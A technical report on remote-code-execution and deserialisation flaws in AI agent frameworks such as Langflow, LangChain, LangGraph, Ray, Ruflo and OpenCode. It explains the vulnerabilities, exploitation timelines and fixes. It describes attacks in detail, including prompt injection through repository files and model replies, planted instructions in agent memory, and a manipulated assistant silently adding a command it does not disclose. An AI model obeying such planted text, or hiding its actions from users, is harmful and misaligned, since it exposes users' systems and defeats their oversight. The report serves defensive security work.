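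Adding entries to a blocklist helps only until somebody finds another omission. Python lets programs look up functions by name, build names from fragments of text and reach one object through another, so an attacker has practically unlimited ways to write a forbidden action. Blocklists also reject harmless code, as the LlamaIndex repair in the previous section did with the word "attach". They are still useful for alerts, since a forbidden call in the answer to an arithmetic question is a strong sign of an attack.

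Restricting the language means running the model's text in something that can do less than Python. LangChain tried this by moving to numexpr, but the attempt failed because numexpr's evaluate function passed its input to Python's own eval without cleaning it, according to Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631*. Version 2.8.5 still used eval but first rejected input containing certain characters, such as semicolons, colons and double underscores. Langroid, another framework for building agents, had a similar flaw (CVE-2025-46725), cited by Ma and colleagues. Its document agent passed a model-written expression to the evaluator in pandas, a data analysis library, and an attacker could use that to run commands.

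The approach can work if the evaluator accepts only what the task needs. A calculator, for example, can accept numbers, operators, brackets and a few named functions, and reject everything else. For database queries, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables and a check of the query's structure. They point out that prepared statements, the usual defence against database injection, aren't enough when the model writes the whole query. A prepared statement protects only the values inside a fixed query.

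### Parsing, approval and sandboxes

A program that only needs data from the model can parse the text, working out its structure without running it. EasyDeL, a library for training and serving models, has a parser for tool calls that models write in Python syntax. The parser builds the syntax tree and accepts only literal values, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries with literal keys. A function call in an argument produces an error. The *qwen3_xml_tool_parser* in vllm-mlx handles Qwen's format. It converts each argument to the type in the tool's definition, using Python's literal-only evaluator and a JSON parser for complex types. Both methods give the program the same list or number that eval would, without running code from the model.

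Parsing would have prevented the vLLM flaw, but it doesn't help with PALChain or the CSV agent, because their purpose is to run code written by the model. Parsed values can also be unsafe to use later. For example, an argument that is valid text can still do damage if a tool pastes it into a system command.

A framework can also show the code to a person and wait for approval before running it. This is reasonable in a desktop coding assistant, where the user is the potential victim. It doesn't protect a public chat service, because the person approving the code may be the attacker.

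Approval also depends on what the person sees. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration by Snyk Labs, a security company's research group, against a tool for managing Amazon cloud accounts (CVE-2025-5277). A file in a code repository told the assistant to add an extra command to every call and not mention it. The user then made a routine request for a list of storage folders. A dialogue box that named only the tool would have looked correct, and so would any summary from the manipulated model. The user could have caught the attack only if the application itself had displayed the full command and the user had read it. People who approve dozens of routine requests a day tend to stop reading them.

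With a sandbox, the framework doesn't have to judge whether the code is safe. It sends the code to a separate environment that holds no keys, has only the files for the task, and stops the program if it uses too much time or memory. The environment returns the result as text. If the CSV agent had worked this way, an attacker could still have run Python, but only on a temporary machine with a copy of one spreadsheet.

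Isolation of the generated code has to be enforced from outside the programming language. The Jinja2 attack shows the weakness of sandboxes that some developers build inside the same Python process by hiding dangerous functions from the generated code. It started from an empty string and followed the links between Python's built-in classes until it reached one with access to the operating system. A container is a better barrier because the operating system enforces it, but containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and a kernel flaw can let code out. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but it uses more memory and usually starts more slowly.

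Generated code can still leak data from inside a sandbox if it has network access, as it does by default in vLLM's code interpreter. A later section covers network limits and credential scoping. Text returned from the sandbox is also untrusted, like any other tool result.

A sandbox isolates only the code that developers send to it. An operator who had perfectly isolated vLLM's code interpreter would still have been exposed to the Qwen3-Coder flaw, because the parser called eval in the server process.

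## Servers and tools that run a caller's code or commands

In the flaws in this section, a server or tool runs Python code or system commands from untrusted callers. Most of the examples come from Langflow because it runs users' Python as part of its normal work, so its safety depends on who can submit code. Exploiting Langflow's CSV agent (CVE-2026-27966) required getting a model to write the code, but attackers could exploit the flaws here with one or two web requests and no language model.

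### Langflow's code validator

Langflow's server has an endpoint, /api/v1/validate/code, that checks the Python components users write and returns a list of errors. *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution*, an analysis by the security company Resecurity, reconstructs how the check worked. The server parsed the text into a syntax tree and tried to import each module that the code named. It then compiled each function definition into a form that Python can run and passed the result to exec.

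The last step, defining the function, can run an attacker's code even if nobody calls the function. Python evaluates default arguments once, when it reaches the definition. For example, if a function stamps documents with a time and its default is the current time, every document gets the time at which the program started. A default can be any expression, including one that starts another program. Python also evaluates decorators (functions that wrap the new function) at this point and, in some versions, type annotations. An attacker could therefore put a command in a default argument and ask the server to check the function, and the server ran the command during the check.

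The Langflow endpoint originally let callers run code without an account. This flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a score of 9.8, and Paganini (2025), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, reported its KEV listing on 6 May 2025. The developers then made the endpoint require a login but left the exec call in place.

Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found that the endpoint was still dangerous and reported it through the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), the company's programme for passing flaws to software makers. According to ZDI's *(0Day) Langflow exec_globals Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* (2026), the report went to the project on 18 July 2025. ZDI asked for updates in September and for the fix in October, and in December it warned that it would publish. It published the flaw on 9 January 2026 as CVE-2026-0770, labelled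 a "zero-day", a flaw that becomes public before a fix exists. Its only advice to operators was to restrict access to the product.

A short fix eventually stopped the server from running any of the submitted code. The server still parses and compiles the code, which is enough to find syntax errors. According to Resecurity, version 1.10.1 includes the fix and an automated test to check that default arguments stay unevaluated. IBM, which publishes security bulletins for Langflow, was recommending that version by 2 July 2026, nearly six months after ZDI's advisory.

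### A login that anyone could pass

ZDI describes CVE-2026-0770 as needing no authentication, although the endpoint had required a login since the earlier fix. This is probably because a setting called AUTO_LOGIN was on by default. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on CVE-2026-9103, the setting let any caller who could reach the server get an administrator's token, valid for 365 days, without a password. The caller could then use the validator as a logged-in user.

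Langflow's default response headers made this worse by allowing scripts on any website to read its replies, which browsers normally block. A page on an unrelated site could therefore collect the token through the browser of anyone who could reach a Langflow server.

Field Effect, a security company, describes a public demonstration that combined the two faults by using auto-login to get administrative access, then submitting code to the validator. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes CVE-2026-9198 as a chain of several Langflow functions that lets strangers run code on versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026), an alert of 6 August, also reports attacks using this vulnerability.

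Not counting that chain, the validator has at least five CVE identifiers, and their version ranges don't match. Resecurity gives 1.7.3 as the last version affected by CVE-2026-0770, as does *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identifed in LangFlow*, a notice from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-7873 describes the same fault in every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-6543 lists Langflow Desktop, the edition for personal computers, as affected from 1.0.0 to 1.8.4. An operator running version 1.9 who looked up only CVE-2026-0770 would wrongly conclude that the server was safe.

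The labels also understate the risk. IBM describes the validator flaw CVE-2026-8481 as open to "any authenticated user", but on a server with the default settings, that included everyone who could connect.

In Langflow versions up to and including 1.10.1, turning off auto-login can leave a default administrator account in place, according to *H3-2026-0055*, an advisory from the security company Horizon3.ai. Langflow creates this account, with a fixed, publicly known name and password, when auto-login is on. It should remove the account when the operator disables the setting, but the removal fails if anyone has already logged in to it, as happens in normal use. The server then still accepts the default password.

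### Flow definitions supplied by strangers

Some Langflow endpoints have to work without a login so that, for example, visitors to a company's website can use its chatbot. Langflow lets users mark a flow as public, and anyone with the flow's identifier can then run it. Before running a flow, the server builds it, which includes loading each component's Python code.

OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory for CVE-2026-33017, describes a flaw in Langflow's endpoint for building public flows. The endpoint accepted an optional field containing a flow definition, and if a caller filled it in, the server built that definition instead of the stored one. The definition's components could contain any Python, which the server passed to exec during the build, before the flow itself started. Langflow's endpoint for logged-in users has the same field, presumably so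 that they can test unsaved changes. The developers seem to have carried it over to the public version, where nobody had a good reason to use it.

An attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which appears in shared links. If auto-login was on, the attacker could instead take an administrator's token and create a public flow.

The developers had fixed CVE-2025-3248 by adding a login, but a public flow has to work without one. The advisory instead recommended removing the field, so that strangers could run only what the flow's owner had saved.

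The advisory appeared without a fixed version, and the affected range has since grown. The advisory gave 1.8.1 as the last affected version, Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gave 1.8.2, and GCVE, a European vulnerability database, lists everything before 1.9.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48519*, the same endpoint still accepted Python inside a caller's flow components until version 1.9.2.

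IBM's *Security Bulletin* on the PythonCodeStructuredTool component describes another way for attackers to run code, through one of the component's template fields while a public flow is being built. By then the developers had written a guard that stops public flows from executing code, but IBM reports that they didn't apply it to a newer public route that lets outside agents call a Langflow agent (CVE-2026-19286). Strangers could again run Python on servers that had this route enabled and an agent published without authentication.

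Each fix protected one route to exec and left any route that developers overlooked or added later unprotected. A check at the point where Langflow loads code would be more reliable, because every route passes through it. But that check would depend on whether a definition came from the server's own database or from a stranger's request, and that information may no longer be available at that point.

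### From advisory to attack

The Langflow project published the advisory for CVE-2026-33017 on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. The security company Sysdig then set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks, running vulnerable copies of Langflow. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first attempt to exploit them at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory.

Over the first 48 hours, Sysdig counted six source addresses, perhaps belonging to only two or three operators. Four of them began by sending nearly identical test commands to find vulnerable servers. Sysdig thinks that one operator controlled all four, using a private template for nuclei, a common scanning tool. Another attacker used custom scripts to list directories and try to download a second program. At 20:55, less than 25 hours after the advisory, the most advanced attacker began collecting environment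 variables, where Langflow servers usually keep model keys and database passwords, and then read configuration files.

The advisory included a complete working request, so Sysdig's statement that no public exploit existed at the time is true only of separate exploit code. Sysdig says the attackers built their exploit from the advisory, and the scanner began by creating a flow, a step that the advisory sets out for servers with auto-login. The 20 hours therefore show how long it took somebody to adapt published instructions, which is easier than working out an attack from a description. Sysdig could only see attacks on its own decoys, so attackers may have reached real servers sooner.

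CISA added the flaw to KEV on 25 March, according to GCVE's copy of the entry, and Help Net Security reports that US federal agencies had until 8 April to deal with it. The validator flaw, CVE-2026-0770, took much longer to reach KEV. Resecurity dates the first observed exploitation to 27 June 2026 and counts more than 220 attempts from 64 addresses before CISA listed the flaw on 21 July. But CISA's assessment in the CVE record, as GCVE reproduces it, is dated 23 January and marks exploitation as "active". Either attacks began within two weeks of ZDI's advisory, or CISA updated the assessment later without changing its date.

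| | CVE-2026-33017 (public flows) | CVE-2026-0770 (code validator) |
|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | 17 March 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| First attack that researchers observed | 18 March 2026 | 27 June 2026 |
| CISA's KEV listing | 25 March 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| First fixed version | 1.9.0, with a related fix in 1.9.2 | 1.10.1 |

A third Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, became public in January 2026. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* reports that the security company VulnCheck first saw attackers using it about eight months later. One plausible reason for the difference is the amount of detail available. ZDI's advisory for CVE-2026-0770 names the faulty endpoint in two short paragraphs and gives no example, and VulnCheck knew of no public exploit for CVE-2026-0768. Three flaws in one product are too few to confirm this, and the difference may instead reflect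 attackers' growing interest in Langflow over the year.

Sysdig, which sells software that detects attacks in progress, cites figures from the Zero Day Clock project. They show that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024, while organisations take about 20 days to install a patch. That median can only cover flaws that somebody exploited, so it is a poor guide to the average flaw. Langflow's case fits the trend, though, and attackers still use its older flaws. VulnCheck has recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts on its Langflow decoys through three flaws, including CVE-2025-3248.

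### Local services that a web page can reach

Outsiders can sometimes reach AI tools that developers run only on their own computers, though many developers assume they can't. One example is Ray, an open-source framework for spreading Python and machine-learning work across many processors. Its developers knew that a malicious web page might send requests to a copy of Ray on the visitor's machine, so they tried to block requests from browsers. Ray rejected any request whose User-Agent header, which identifies the software sending it, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers traditionally do.

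According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers could get past this check in Firefox and Safari. Those browsers let a page's script change the header's text, so the check did not recognize the request as coming from a browser.

The attacker still had to get around the browser's rule that a page on one site can't read replies from another. DNS rebinding does this by changing the address that a site's name points to. When a developer opens a page on the attacker's domain, the browser looks up the domain's numeric address and loads the page. The attacker then points the domain to 127.0.0.1, the "loopback" address that every computer uses for itself, so the script's next request to its own domain goes to the developer's machine. The browser lets the script read the reply because the domain name hasn't changed.

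An attacker could therefore run shell commands on the developer's computer if the developer visited a malicious site, or a legitimate one showing a compromised advertisement. Attackers could also use the flaw, CVE-2025-62593, against other Ray installations on the same network. It became public in November 2025 with a CVSS v4 score of 9.4, and Ray 2.52.0 fixes it. In August 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to act.

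Paperclip, a platform for running groups of AI agents, had a similar flaw. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a local mode that accepted requests only from the same machine and treated them all as coming from an administrator. A web page could use DNS rebinding to import a malicious agent, and starting that agent ran the attacker's command. The developers fixed this by making Paperclip check the host name in each request.

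### Ruflo and the memory that survives a patch

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, coordinates groups of agents for the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that Noma Security found CVE-2026-59726, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Without logging in, an attacker could run code in a Ruflo deployment, read users' conversations and steal the keys for model providers.

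The attacker could also change the agents' memory, the stored text that agents consult in later tasks. For example, the attacker could add an instruction to copy every report to an outside address. Installing the fixed version closes the original route but doesn't remove the instruction, so agents would still read it and might follow it.

Calling this a new class of risk, as SC Media's report does, seems too strong, because a stolen password or an extra administrator account also survives a patch. That's why operators investigate after a break-in. Altered memory is harder to find, however. A security scanner can recognise a known malicious program, but a planted note is ordinary language stored among thousands of legitimate notes.

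Noma disclosed the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours. The fix also made a locked-down configuration the default. The recommended clean-up includes replacing the model keys, checking the memory for tampering and rebuilding containers from a clean image. Rebuilding a container doesn't change memory stored in a database outside it, so the operator has to check that memory separately or restore a copy from before the attack.

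### OpenCode and the sign-in address

OpenCode, a coding agent that developers run on their own computers, can use tools from remote MCP servers. On 19 October 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a flaw that let a malicious server run code on the developer's machine during sign-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Signing in uses OAuth, a standard that lets users log in on a service's own web page without giving the application their password. The MCP server gives OpenCode the address of the sign-in page, and OpenCode opens it in the user's browser. On Windows, OpenCode did this with a library called "open", which passed the address to PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell.

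Some characters that are normal in a web address have a special meaning to a shell, which reads text as instructions. The library should have quoted the address so that the shell would treat all of it as plain text, but its quoting was faulty, and PowerShell could interpret part of the address as a command. Pillar reports that this command injection needed no further action or consent from the user. The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows machine.

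### Whether a malicious server is the user's own problem

Pillar reported the flaw privately at the end of August. A month later, OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, confirmed it had received the report but said that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", meaning that Anomaly had not committed to protecting users from them.

Anomaly's position has some merit. The user chooses which servers to add, and an MCP server that runs as a local program can already do anything the user can. A user who installs a malicious one has in effect installed malware, and no check inside OpenCode can undo that. Developers of a coding agent might reasonably put their effort elsewhere.

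The argument is much weaker for remote servers. Users expect a remote server to answer requests, as a website does, and wouldn't accept a browser that let websites run commands on their computers. An attacker can also take over a legitimate server after the user has added it. The MCP specification warns about untrusted tool descriptions, which implies that its designers expected some servers to be hostile.

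Pillar's severity score of 9.8 is also open to question. It assumes that the victim does nothing, but somebody has to connect OpenCode to the server. If a scorer counts that as user interaction, the user interaction factor falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score becomes 8.8, which is "high" instead of "critical". Pillar's assumption is fairer when an attacker takes over a server that the user added long ago.

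Anomaly fixed the flaw anyway, on 28 September in version 1.18.33, without a CVE or a security advisory. Vulnerability scanners compare installed versions with published records, so they would not have alerted a company running 1.18.32. Until Pillar's report came out three weeks later, users had no particular reason to hurry to update, even though an attacker could compare the two releases and find the change.

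Langflow's users had the opposite problem. They knew about CVE-2026-0770 for months but had no fix to install, and the advisory for CVE-2026-33017 included a working request that attackers could use before it listed a safe version. Publishing the fix and the advisory together avoids both situations. ZDI probably had little choice but to publish in January, since it had waited almost six months for the developers.

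### Authentication by default

From the moment it is installed, a server that can run code should refuse every request without a valid credential. Operators rarely change default settings, particularly if the software already works. A common solution is to generate a random secret when the program first starts and show it to the person at the keyboard, as the programming notebook Jupyter does. The user pastes the secret once, and a stranger on the network can't easily guess it. A fixed default password doesn't keep strangers out, because anyone can look it up.

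Authentication also fails to protect a server if strangers can give themselves an account with enough access. Mascellino describes a second Paperclip flaw, CVE-2026-41679, in its authenticated mode. Anyone could register without confirming an email address and then approve their own request for a powerful access key. Only administrators could create a new "company" (Paperclip's unit for a group of agents) directly, but the permission checks were looser for importing one. Imported agents could start programs on the server, so a newly registered stranger could run commands. The fix requires administrator rights for these imports too.

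Functions that must stay public should run only what the owner has stored and accept only ordinary input from visitors, such as chat messages. Cal-CSIC recommends that, until a patch is available, operators take Langflow off the internet, put it behind a proxy that requires a login, and set alerts for unexpected outgoing connections and new programs that Langflow starts. The login also blocks a chatbot's public visitors, so operators with public flows may have to switch them off temporarily.

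### Binding safely to the local machine

A program used only by the person running it should listen on the loopback address, which other computers can't connect to. This blocks most attackers without limiting the user. Some server software listens on all network addresses by default, often because that makes it easier to run in a container, so anyone on the same office or café network can try to connect.

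As Ray and Paperclip show, the user's browser can still carry an attacker's request to a loopback address. After DNS rebinding, the request's Host header still contains the attacker's domain, so a service that accepts only expected names, such as "localhost", will reject it. A script can't change that header as it could the User-Agent in Ray's case. Listing the few acceptable names is also much easier than recognising every browser.

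A secret token adds a second barrier, because a hostile page doesn't have it. The service must not issue the token to anyone who requests it, as Langflow's auto-login did, and its cross-origin settings shouldn't let unrelated sites read its responses.

### Passing arguments without a shell

The important change in OpenCode 1.18.33 was a newer version of the library, which quotes the web address correctly. Many developers first think of checking the address, for example by accepting only those that begin with "https", and the release added such a check too. According to Pillar, this check could not have stopped the attack alone, because an attacker can place the command inside a valid HTTPS address.

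Pillar recommends avoiding the shell. A program can start another program directly by giving its name and a list of arguments, and the operating system passes each argument as data. No shell reads the address, so characters that a shell would treat as instructions have no special effect. In Python, this means passing a list to the subprocess module and leaving its shell option off.

The method doesn't help if the program being started is itself a shell that interprets the address as part of a command, which is close to what happened in OpenCode. Windows programs also receive their arguments as a single line of text and split it up themselves, so the library that assembles the line still has to quote it correctly. The method also doesn't help if the caller can choose which program to start, as with Paperclip's imported agents. In that case, the only useful check is on who is allowed to make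 the request.

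## Code execution through deserialised state and model files

The servers in the previous section ran code that arrived in a request. Code can also arrive in data that a program loads later, such as an agent's saved state, a cached result or a downloaded model. Whether loading the data can run that code depends on the data's format and on how the program rebuilds objects from it.

### How loading a pickle runs code

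Python's standard tool for turning objects into bytes (serialisation) and back is pickle, which can handle almost any object, including instances of user-defined classes.

Loading a pickle file can execute code because the file contains instructions as well as data. Python's loader carries out the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or collect values into a list. One instruction names a module and a class or function inside it, which the loader imports. Another, REDUCE, makes the loader call the imported class or function with arguments from the stack.

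To rebuild a date, for example, a pickle names Python's date class, supplies the stored value and calls the class. The loader doesn't check that the named function builds an object, so an attacker can write a pickle that names the function for running system commands and supplies a command as its argument. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning model files, describes harmless test files built this way that print a word when a program loads them.

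The command runs while the loader is still reading the bytes, so the program can't protect itself by checking the type of the finished object. The file can also produce a normal object, in which case the program carries on as usual and the user notices nothing.

### Formats that hold only data

JSON can express text, numbers, true and false, an empty value, lists, and dictionaries (sets of named values). It can't express "import this function and call it", so reading a JSON file doesn't run code from it.

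Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, applies the same idea to model weights, which are large arrays of numbers. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which is JSON and gives each array's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The raw numbers fill the rest of the file, and a loader only has to copy them into memory.

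These formats are safer because they can express less. JSON has no type for dates or for instances of a programmer's own classes, and a framework that saves an agent's state needs both. Developers therefore often add a convention in which a dictionary with a special marker stands for an object, and the framework's loading code builds that object. The loading code then treats some of the data in the file as instructions. LangChain and LangGraph both used conventions like this that had serious flaws.

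### LangGrinch: data that passes for an object

LangChain marks its own saved objects with the key "lc". Its dumps() and dumpd() functions convert objects into text or dictionaries, and load() and loads() convert them back.

Ordinary data can also contain the key "lc", so the saving functions needed to escape it, or mark it as plain data. Spreadsheet programs similarly put quotation marks around a CSV cell that contains a comma, so that the comma isn't mistaken for the start of a new column. LangChain didn't escape the key, so if a user's dictionary contained "lc" and the right accompanying fields, LangChain saved it unchanged and treated it as one of its own objects on reloading.

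Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security company Cyata, found CVE-2025-68664, which has a severity score of 9.3. Cyata (2025) nicknamed it LangGrinch because the advisory came out just before Christmas. The flaw had been in the library for two and a half years. According to Cyata, researchers missed it partly because they tend to examine the function that loads data, whereas the fault was a missing step in the function that saves it.

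Secrets were the easiest thing to steal. LangChain's format includes a placeholder for secrets, which holds the name of an environment variable, and by default load() replaced it with the variable's value. An attacker who got a placeholder into saved data could therefore read an API key if the application later showed them the reloaded data, for example in a conversation's history.

Attackers could also make LangChain create objects. It allowed only classes from a list of approved packages, and most of these do nothing harmful when created. Cyata found that LangChain's connector to Amazon's model service is an exception because it sends a web request as soon as it is created. An attacker could choose the request's address and put a secret placeholder in one of its headers, so the server would send the attacker any of its environment variables. This worked even if the attacker never saw the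 model's answers.

The project's GitHub advisory, *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), lists only three approved packages, none of which includes the Amazon connector. Cyata's longer list is probably the better guide, because Cyata's attack used that connector.

It is less clear whether LangGrinch allows code execution. One class that LangChain would create is a prompt template, which can use Jinja2, a template library that can run Python. Creating the template isn't enough, because the application also has to fill it in later. Cyata suspected that loading alone might be enough to run code but had not confirmed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* rates the flaw critical because remote attackers could run arbitrary code. The 9.3 score fits Cyata's account better, because it is based on a complete loss of confidentiality, a small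 effect on integrity and none on availability, which describes theft of secrets. The difference between theft and code execution may matter little to a victim whose stolen keys control its cloud account.

### From a prompt to a saved object

An attacker doesn't need access to the saved data, because a language model can put the forged object there. LangChain stores a model's reply in a message object that holds the text and two free-form fields, additional_kwargs and response_metadata, for extra information that comes with the reply. An attacker could use indirect prompt injection to influence what the reply puts in these fields.

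LangChain then saves and reloads the message in normal operation, for example when streaming (sending partial results to the user while the agent is still running). The forged object takes effect when LangChain reloads the message, although the developer never called load() and may not know that LangChain does.

GitHub's advisory lists twelve affected uses, including two streaming functions, message history, several caches, one kind of vector store and prompts downloaded from LangChain's public hub. The newer version of event streaming, v2, isn't affected.

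Both the advisory and Cyata describe model replies as the most common route, but neither reports an actual attack or measures how often a prompt succeeds. A reply that contains the right text does no harm unless that text is turned into a dictionary, for instance when a component parses JSON that the model wrote. The chance of success therefore depends on the model provider and on how the application handles replies.

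### What the patch changed

LangChain's developers published the advisory on 23 December 2025, 19 days after Cyata's report, with fixes in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the langchain-core package. The saving functions now wrap any ordinary dictionary that contains the key "lc", so that it loads as plain data.

The developers also changed three defaults in load() and loads() to limit the damage if another forged object gets through. By default, the functions no longer read secrets from environment variables or create Jinja2 templates, and they build only a restricted set of classes. Programmers who need other classes have to list them.

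Some of LangChain's older code didn't use the restricted set and still called load() with the setting that permits every class LangChain can save. GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026) announced this further flaw, CVE-2026-44843, in May 2026 with a score of 8.2. Safety's *PyPI* (2026) lists message history and the two streaming functions as affected, all among the twelve uses in the December advisory. According to Rapid7, the flaw lets attackers create only LangChain's own objects, not arbitrary Python objects, and versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix it. Operators who installed only the December patch still need this fix.

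LangChain's JavaScript library lacked the same step, according to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025). This flaw is tracked separately as CVE-2025-68665, and a company that uses both languages has to update both libraries.

### LangGraph: a checkpoint that nobody saved

About two weeks before he reported LangGrinch, Porat told LangChain's developers about flaws in LangGraph's checkpointers. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), published by the security company Check Point, describes how an attacker could combine two flaws to run code on the server.

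The chain starts with an SQL injection flaw, CVE-2025-67644, in LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer. A caller can filter the checkpointer's list of saved snapshots, for example to those whose "user_id" is "alice". The checkpointer correctly passed the value "alice" to the database separately from the query, but it pasted the field name "user_id" directly into the query text. If the name contained a quotation mark, the database treated what followed as part of the query.

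On its own, the injection let an attacker see snapshots that the filter should have hidden, such as other users' conversations. But SQL's UNION operator adds the results of a second query to those of the first, and the second query can consist entirely of values the attacker supplied. The attacker could therefore add a complete forged snapshot to the results, which LangGraph deserialised along with the real ones. The forged snapshot existed only in the query's results, so the attacker didn't need permission to write to the database.

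Deserialising the forged snapshot ran code because of the second flaw, CVE-2026-28277. LangGraph stores snapshots in msgpack, a compact binary format similar to JSON. Msgpack supports custom data types, and LangGraph uses one to rebuild Python objects. This type contains a module name, the name of an item in that module, and an argument. The loading code imported the module and called the named item with the argument.

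The same steps make pickle dangerous. LangGraph's developers had disabled pickle for checkpoints by default, but their own msgpack type gave an attacker much the same power because it did not restrict which function the data could specify.

### Which deployments were exposed

An attacker could use the full chain only if the team ran LangGraph on its own servers with the SQLite checkpointer, and the application gave outsiders access to get_state_history() and let them choose the names of the fields to filter by. An application that always filtered by "user_id" and accepted only the value from the user wasn't vulnerable to this attack. LangChain's hosted service, LangSmith Deployment, uses PostgreSQL and wasn't vulnerable either. The Redis checkpointer had a similar injection flaw, CVE-2026-27022.

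According to Porat, LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but he doesn't estimate how many installations met all the conditions. The share was probably low, because SQLite keeps a whole database in one file and mostly suits small or local deployments.

LangChain's developers gave each flaw a modest severity rating. The GitHub advisory *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025) argues that users who can choose field names would probably already have legitimate access to the database. This is hard to reconcile with the advisory's example of vulnerable code, a web endpoint that takes the field name from the request.

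GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) calls the other flaw a "post-exploitation" issue, because the attacker must first be able to write to the checkpoint store. The developers added that they knew of no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments. This was reasonable for teams that had installed the SQL fix three months earlier, but wrong for anyone still on the old SQLite checkpointer, because the forged snapshot made write access unnecessary. Porat had reported both flaws on the same day, 19 November 2025.

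The severity scores have the same weakness because each describes one flaw in isolation. The SQL injection is scored 7.3, and OSV's *LangGraph* (2026) lists the msgpack flaw at 6.8. An operator who read the two advisories separately would have had little reason to suspect that the two flaws together let an outsider run commands on the server.

### Fixes that operators have to switch on

Version 3.0.1 of langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite fixed the SQL injection on 10 December 2025, which breaks the attack chain. The msgpack fix in LangGraph 1.0.10, released on 5 March 2026, added a list of types that LangGraph may rebuild, but by default LangGraph still rebuilds unlisted types and only logs a warning.

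Setting the environment variable LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK gives operators real protection. LangGraph then rebuilds only a short list of harmless types, such as dates, and the types declared in the application's own graph. According to GitHub's advisory, some checkpointers don't support allowing the graph's declared types, in which case LangGraph may skip the check. An OSV (2026) record, last updated in May, lists no known public patch. A patch is now available, but it gives little protection to operators who keep the default setting.

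LangGraph's developers probably chose a lenient default because a strict one could stop existing agents from loading their old snapshots. In June 2026 they disclosed that checkpoints saved as JSON could also make LangGraph rebuild unexpected objects and possibly run code (CVE-2026-48775). The fix narrowed what the loader would rebuild, and this did affect old snapshots. According to OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), some from before October 2025 now load as plain dictionaries instead of the original objects. Five days before the disclosure, Porat had written that the JSON route did not lead to code execution.

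In November 2025, GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) had already described another code execution flaw involving JSON checkpoints, CVE-2025-64439. According to Docker Scout, the developers fixed it by allowing only approved combinations of module and class, and they stopped recommending JSON for saving checkpoints.

### The caching layer

LangGraph can also cache the result of a step, so that an agent doesn't repeat slow or expensive work. The cache used the same serialiser as the checkpointers, but with a riskier setting that fell back to pickle when msgpack couldn't store a value. Each entry had a format label, and the cache unpickled any entry labelled "pickle". An attacker who could write to the cache could run code by adding a malicious entry with that label.

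GitHub's *LangGraph* (2026) scores the flaw, CVE-2026-27794, at 6.6. Caching is off by default, so a developer has to set up a cache and choose which steps use it before the flaw can be exploited. The attacker also needs write access to the cache, for example through a Redis server that has no password or that several teams share. Version 4.0.0 of langgraph-checkpoint turned off the pickle fallback.

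| Flaw | Public since | How the attacker's data gets in | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644, SQL injection | December 2025 | a field name in a history request | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27794, pickle in the cache | February 2026 | write access to the cache | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-28277, msgpack checkpoints | March 2026 | write access to the checkpoint store, or the SQL injection | langgraph 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
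| CVE-2026-48775, JSON checkpoints | June 2026 | write access to the checkpoint store | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

The developers describe the last three as ways for an attacker who is already inside to go further, and they report no known attacks using either of the checkpoint-loading flaws. But write access to a cache is easier to get than it sounds, because operators often see its contents as disposable and protect it less carefully than a main database. If a program rebuilds objects from a store, anyone who can write to that store may be able to run code in the program, so operators should restrict write access as tightly as access to the code itself. The checkpoint advisories also recommend replacing credentials after any suspected break-in.

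### Model files that run code

A downloaded model is also saved state, but a stranger may have created it. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has traditionally saved them with pickle. Loading such a file runs whatever instructions it contains, with the developer's permissions. The file can also include working weights, so the model answers questions normally after the hidden code has run.

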